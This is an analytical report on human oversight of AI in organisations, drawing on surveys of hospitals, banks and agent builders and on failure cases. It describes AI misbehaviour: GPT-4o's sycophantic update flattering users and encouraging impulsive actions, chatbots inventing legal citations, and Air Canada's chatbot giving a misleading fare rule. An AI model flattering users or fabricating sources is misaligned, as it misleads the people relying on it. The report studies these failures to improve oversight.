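A regulator's rules give an organisation a starting point but, like the laws described earlier, may set no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Elsewhere, individual managers decide how LLMs are used. In *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation*, de Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos (2026) studied a software organisation of about 1,200 people, based mainly in South America. In January 2026 they sent a written questionnaire to 25 of its 57 project managers, chosen at random, and ten replied. The answers to the question "How are decisions related to LLM usage currently handled in your projects?" mostly described informal decisions made case by case. One manager had separated tasks where staff could use a model freely from those that needed stricter review, while another had never had to make a specific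 decision about LLM use.

Ten managers at one company are too few to show how common this is, and their projects produce software rather than decisions about patients. But the approach has a clear weakness, because two managers can give opposite answers about the same use, and if neither writes down a reason, nobody can later check who was right.

### A financial firm's review committees

A more formal process can fail too. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) draws on interviews in 2025 with 17 leaders at a global financial firm, called FinCo in the briefing. The briefing comes from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) research centre funded by member companies.

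FinCo's staff had begun using outside AI tools without permission in late 2022. The firm responded with a set of principles, including a ban on automated decision-making, and a company-wide policy that took close to a year and involved hundreds of people. It also set up committees to review each proposed use. A risk rating determined where a proposal went:

- Regional committees reviewed low-risk and medium-risk proposals every month.
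- A corporate committee reviewed high-risk proposals every quarter.

The policy was out of date by the time FinCo finished it. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. FinCo had built a secure internal tool that logged conversations and masked personal details, but staff needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to open it. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which became more widely used than before.

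A monthly meeting should add no more than a month to a decision. Van der Meulen and colleagues blame the rest of the delay on queues, because the committees received more proposals than they could handle and didn't prioritise low-risk ones. The risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams also applied their own separate criteria. The rating changed which committee read a proposal but didn't meaningfully reduce the amount of review.

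Another regulated organisation in the same research let teams with low-risk projects go ahead with approved tools and sent only high-risk projects to a full committee. It also rechecked approved projects later to see whether their risk had changed. These later checks would reveal, for example, that an insurer's staff had started using a summarising tool to decide refusals.

FinCo's board ordered a redesign, but van der Meulen and colleagues report no results from it. They also don't count harmful errors before and after the committees began work, so the case documents the drawbacks of slow review without showing whether the review prevented any harm. Six months is far too long for a drafting tool, but for a model that would deny treatment, it could be a reasonable time in which to build test cases and measure what share of errors the reviewers catch.

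### Testing and monitoring in hospitals

The best official figures on testing come from American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used a survey sent to the chief executive of every US hospital, with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology fill it in. Between April and September 2024, 2,253 non-federal general hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%.

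The survey covers predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of returning to hospital, so it isn't direct evidence about generative models. The figures below come from the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Activity | At least a few models | All or most models | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Testing for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
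| Evaluation or monitoring after release | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only 3% of hospitals said they did not evaluate models for accuracy, 5% said this for bias, and 3% said they did no monitoring (100% minus the first and last columns). Far more said they didn't know. If the person best placed to answer doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, an investigator may struggle to find the results of any monitoring.

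Small changes in what counts as testing can produce very different headline figures. In the 2023 round, 80% of hospitals had tested at least a few models for accuracy, and 63% had tested all or most of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which appears to describe the same round, gives 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, based on tests on the hospital's own data, which matter most to its patients.

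The question about monitoring is even less specific, because a hospital that checked a model once, a month after launch, could give the same answer as one that audits a random sample every week.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasised monitoring. Yet only 58% of the hospitals in Chang and colleagues' study reported monitoring all or most of their models, and the true share may be lower. Chang and colleagues weighted the replies to adjust for differences in size, ownership and region between hospitals that answered and those that didn't, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't answer because they had little testing to report.

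The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing, perhaps because they have fewer staff to do it.

There is less evidence on generative AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports no known earlier systematic national analysis of generative AI use in US hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept questions on AI adoption and use in its latest questionnaire, so newer figures should follow.

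### How much banks let AI decide

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms in Britain about AI. The latest published round, the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covers all kinds of AI. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that three-quarters of the 118 firms surveyed used AI. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it.

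According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 2% of the firms' AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. A further 55% involved some automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those left only critical or ambiguous decisions to people.

The 2% is a share of uses, not of decisions. If the insurer had 50 uses for AI and 49 of them drafted emails, it would report 2% even if the fiftieth refused 2,000 patients a month. The figures also predate most firms' use of agents. The UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions that an updated survey is under way.

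A newer international survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), found that 52% of the financial firms that responded were at least piloting agents, and 23% had gone beyond a pilot. The survey covered 628 organisations, of which 352 were financial firms and the rest AI vendors and regulators. Partner organisations helped to circulate the questionnaire, so the respondents aren't a random sample.

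Loss of human oversight was among the top risks for 55% of the firms. The figure was 60% among traditional financial institutions and 42% among regulators. These answers are a poor guide to a firm's controls, because a firm can worry about oversight without having any.

When asked who should be accountable, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated firm, but only 18% of firms agreed. Firms most often preferred to decide case by case. If an insurer hasn't decided who is responsible before a patient is harmed, its supplier, its regulator and its own managers may each expect someone else to answer for the error.

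### Limits on agents in use

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked the people who build agents how they control them. Their best-known figures come from two sources, an online survey and 20 case studies.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 68% run for at most ten steps | Survey, 60 answers | Steps an agent can take before it needs input from a user |
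| 74% use human evaluation | Survey, 31 answers | Systems whose builders ticked at least one human method on a list |
| 70% leave the model as supplied | 14 of 20 case studies | Teams that don't train the model further |
| 75% have no benchmark | 15 of 20 case studies | Teams without a set of test tasks and expected answers |

Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at a conference, at a meetup, in an online course and on social media between July and October 2025. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so its response rate can't be calculated. It drew 306 valid replies, 86 of them about systems in production or a pilot. Every question in the analysis was optional, so the numbers of answers are much smaller.

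The 68% figure is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks, because the question was how many steps could run "until user input is required", and that input might be an expert's approval or a customer's next question. In about 8% of the deployed systems, the main user was another piece of software. The number of steps is also a poor measure of possible harm, since the insurer's model could read a file, refuse the request and send the letter in three steps.

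Pan and colleagues describe the other survey figure, 74%, as the share of respondents who depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but their question asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in the system's output, not to say which mattered most. The human methods included expert review, crowdsourced feedback and manual red-teaming. About half of respondents ticked methods that use a model as a judge, and 39% combined these with human checks. There were only 31 answers, so even if the sample were random, the true figure behind the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%.

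The case studies give a better idea of how the controls fit together. One team's agent helps clinicians prepare the approval requests they send to insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. A second model scores each answer. Experts receive the low-scoring answers, and the team samples the high-scoring ones. But the team learns of many errors only when an approval is late or money is lost.

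Permission limits were common among the 20 teams, and six let their agents read data but not change anything. Only 39% of survey respondents had formally compared their agent with an alternative such as ordinary software or human staff.

### How developers check an agent's work

"Human evaluation" can mean anything from reading every line to glancing at a summary. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, which sells such agents. The researchers recruited the developers through contacts and referrals.

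The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent while it ran, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. Others took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
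- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One respondent had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although the tests of combined judges show that models often make the same mistakes.

Some of these shortcuts make sense in software, where a good set of tests can catch many errors in seconds. An insurer has no equivalent test for whether an operation is medically necessary, so a claims reviewer who reads the model's summary instead of the medical file lacks that protection. These developers were also heavy users at well-funded companies, so people with less experience and time may check less carefully.

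### Why a written policy is weak evidence

A bank in Bosch and colleagues' study requires a person in the loop for every AI system, but an engineering lead there described staff copying AI-generated content into their work without recording its source. The bank could truthfully report in a survey that human review is compulsory, even though reviewers can't apply the rule to text that nobody has identified as AI-generated.

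A policy protects patients only if staff know about it, have time to follow it and do so, and if the control it requires works. Surveys often measure only awareness. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, for example, examined whether nurses' awareness of workplace policy was associated with their use of generative AI, but not whether they followed the policy.

Suppose the insurer's policy requires clinicians to read the medical file before they uphold a refusal. The head of claims would answer yes to a survey about human review. The software's logs might show that clinicians opened the file for only 1,500 of the month's 2,000 proposed refusals. The policy would then have failed 500 patients, but the survey answer would still be yes.

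Logs also have gaps. The insurer's logs record that a reviewer opened a file, but not whether they read it, so the insurer still needs to plant errors to measure what reviewers catch. The logs also omit anything staff do with unapproved tools, which FinCo's staff turned to when the official route became too slow.

Efficiency records can't fill those gaps. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that staff's sense of their workload, logged efficiency and safety didn't consistently improve together. An insurer could log faster decisions and have reviewers who say they feel less burdened, yet still wrongly refuse more patients.

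An outside auditor can look for problems the insurer doesn't want to find. The auditor should look for AI uses missing from the official list and should choose which files to review, because managers could pick the tidiest ones. Suppose the auditor draws 60 refusals at random and finds that a clinician opened the medical file every time. By the rule of three, clinicians could still have skipped the file in up to 5% of all refusals, or 100 a month.

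Audit results also depend on what the auditor tests. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a team at another financial firm that included a risk officer from the start and passed a full audit with no findings. That is encouraging, but an auditor who only checked that the right documents existed could have reached the same result. Pan and colleagues are now pursuing direct audits of deployed agents, which could show how often the controls that builders describe are switched on.

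## Case reports of failures

Failures that reach a court, a client or the press can leave documents showing which controls an organisation had and what got past them. No language model in the cases below had authority to refuse anyone a benefit or a treatment. The closest match to the insurer is a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's refusals of care, but the tool there isn't generative AI and the two sides still dispute the facts.

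### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered customers with no employee in the conversation. It replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page on the same website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied six days after the first purchase, but the airline wouldn't pay.

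In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers (Rivers, 2024). The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

It's unclear from the ruling whether the chatbot used generative AI, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. An older chatbot with a badly written script could have given the same answer, and the airline would have been just as responsible for it.

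Testers could have found the contradiction by comparing the answers from Air Canada's chatbot with the pages it linked to. Instead, a customer, Moffatt, found it and sent the airline a screenshot in February 2023, nearly three months after the conversation. An employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Other customers may have received the same answer and paid the full fare without complaining.

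The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the insurer would be unwise to assume that a link to the policy terms protects it. If its chatbot wrongly tells a patient that the plan covers a scan, the patient may have the scan before anyone notices.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check the computer system behind its rules for welfare recipients. The department agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. Just before finishing the report, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI, without the department's approval, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, according to a letter from Deloitte released by the Department of Finance (2025).

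The report, released in July 2025, cited two books that it wrongly attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Fortune (2025) credits the researcher Rudge with spotting the errors, which the *Australian Financial Review* made public in August.

According to Deloitte's letter, its team had training in responsible AI use, including the importance of checking outputs against their sources, and human reviewers corrected some errors but missed others. A library catalogue search would have shown in a minute or two that the cited books didn't exist. The reviewers may have treated citations as clerical and checked their format rather than their content.

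Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and Accounting Times reported that the department agreed the recommendations stood. Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a journalist's enquiry about a problem that is harder to detect. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and, according to the enquiry, used it to support a design principle that the article didn't address. Software that only checked whether a source existed would miss that kind of error.

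The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its client knew the cause of the errors. The client replied that nobody had told it AI was responsible, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. It demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. Fortune later reported that Deloitte had to refund part of the report's cost of about US$290,000.

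### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed arguments that cite cases a chatbot made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

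The best-known sanction came in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

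The control in that case was the lawyers' ordinary duty to check what they file, which existed long before chatbots. No court had authorised the use of ChatGPT. Hicks notes that most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, so they had no professional training in checking filings and often no access to a lawyer.

Professionals still cite cases that don't exist. In November 2026, the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited one to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper as understanding that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". If the newspaper is right, a rule that only covers chatbots wouldn't have helped, because people can use generative AI without deliberately opening an AI tool. The insurer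 would have the same problem if a reviewer searched the web for a treatment guideline and copied the AI answer at the top of the page.

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and judges may be less inclined to write about an error that no longer surprises them. Better models could also leave errors that are harder to notice, such as a real case cited for something it didn't decide.

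### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, although it wasn't making decisions about them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

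OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update passed its checks.

| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness on set cases | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
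| A/B test, comparing versions among a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The expert testers weren't specifically looking for it either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

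The A/B test was a poor check because people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test therefore relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the fault. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it judged its model by doctors' satisfaction, because a model that approved every request would score very well.

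The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring and rollback worked within days, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's account gives no count of people harmed.

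OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a release even when the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testers' doubts carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

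OpenAI made these promises within a week of the rollback, so they aren't evidence that the new process works. Hindsight also makes the testers' warning look clearer than it probably was. Testers may have felt that earlier updates were slightly off too, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of those turned out to be harmless. A company that stopped every release over a vague doubt would release very little, so it is more practical to test the doubt before deciding. OpenAI could have delayed the update while testers gave the old and new versions the same bad plans and counted how often each praised them.

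### A police officer's use of Copilot

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, describes a 2026 case in England in which a model did roughly what its user asked. After a serious assault, the investigating officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot. The officer asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, a document that tells the court how a crime has affected someone, and wanted it to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned this way of preparing any witness statement, but refused to let the offender challenge the four-year sentence. The officer was taken off frontline duties.

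A search for invented facts might have found nothing wrong with such a statement. It is meant to convey the victim's own experience, and using a model to rewrite it to move a judge can distort that experience without adding a false date or event. A police force could prevent this by banning this use of generative AI, or by having the witness compare the final text with the original interview. However, grieving relatives may find it hard to object to a statement that an officer has prepared for them.

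### UnitedHealth's refusals and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is a predictive algorithm, not generative AI. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need nursing facility care after leaving hospital. Patients and patients' estates are suing the company over its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The dispute matters to any insurer that uses a language model because the central question is whether doctors or software refused coverage.

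The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians, and that employees had to follow its estimates or risk losing their jobs. They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, the company promptly refused again. Some patients paid for their own care, and others went without it. According to the plaintiffs, some got worse or died as a result.

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict refuses care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but can't refuse it, and that about 122 physicians make every refusal without relying on the tool. Coordinators use it to plan for patients' discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary.

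Even on that account, the tool could affect refusals indirectly. If it predicts a short stay, a coordinator may review the patient earlier, which creates an earlier opportunity to refuse. The company's records could help settle how independent the physicians were by showing how often they allowed a stay to run past the predicted date and whether managers penalised staff when this happened.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota hasn't decided who is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the court assumed that the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and asked whether the law allowed the case to continue. Federal Medicare law blocked five of the seven claims. The remaining two concern the company's contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

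In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. At that point, the court had not ruled on the contract claims or decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected members.

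#### The "90% error rate"

The UnitedHealth lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of refusals were overturned when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, a figure that *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces to the first allegation.

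Out of 100,000 refusals, those figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 refusals, so the true share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case 90% would be too high an estimate for everyone else. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the last stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, some reversals don't show that the original refusal was wrong.

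A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. If the insurer lost 18 of 20 appeals, it should have clinicians review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

### Missing totals and uncertain causes

None of these case reports includes a count of successful uses. Nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI. If there were a million, the 2,334 known cases would be about 0.2% of them, and if there were ten million, about 0.02%. Many invented citations may also have gone unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that the total isn't large, "all things considered", but the database can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

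Errors that are easy to prove also get more publicity. An opponent has a reason to check a court filing, and a judge may describe the error in a public decision, whereas a sick patient who receives an insurer's refusal letter can't see the file. The large number of reported legal cases therefore doesn't show that lawyers use AI less carefully than insurers do. Robert also reports that Charlotin's coverage is particularly strong for the United States because court information is easier to get there, so comparing countries by their totals would be misleading.

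The count also depends on definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 UK cases by late October, including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales during 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The two figures differ in place, period and standard of proof, so they don't conflict.

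A tracker of AI incidents can also list a case that may not have involved AI. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the section containing them. The court didn't determine where the citations came from, but a commercial tracker listed the case and named generative AI as the system involved, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin acknowledges including some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and describes this as a judgement call.

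Even when the facts are clear, people can reasonably disagree about which control failed.

| Case | Stage with the clearest failure | Argument for another stage |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Validation: testing missed a contradiction between the chatbot and the page it linked to | Monitoring: the airline relied on a customer to report it |
| Deloitte | Use-case selection: staff used AI for jobs the client hadn't approved | Deployment: reviewers missed references they could have looked up |
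| *Mata v. Avianca* | Deployment: lawyers filed the brief without checking that the cases existed | Use-case selection: a general chatbot was a poor tool for finding cases |
| GPT-4o update | Validation: no release test measured sycophancy | Deployment: a slower release would have exposed fewer users |
| Police statement | Use-case selection: the officer used AI to rewrite a victim's experience | Deployment: someone could have compared the statement with the interviews |

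The stage blamed for a failure affects the remedy. If Deloitte blames its reviewers, it will probably give them more training, although they had already had some. If it blames the unapproved use, it might restrict which tools can edit a client's report. Organisations may also prefer to blame the last person who read the output, because that is usually easier than giving up the tool.

The insurer can learn more from errors its own staff catch, because it knows how many cases they handled. If reviewers find an invented clause in 12 of a month's 2,000 proposed refusals before any letters go out to patients, the insurer has a detected rate of 0.6% and 12 complete files to investigate.
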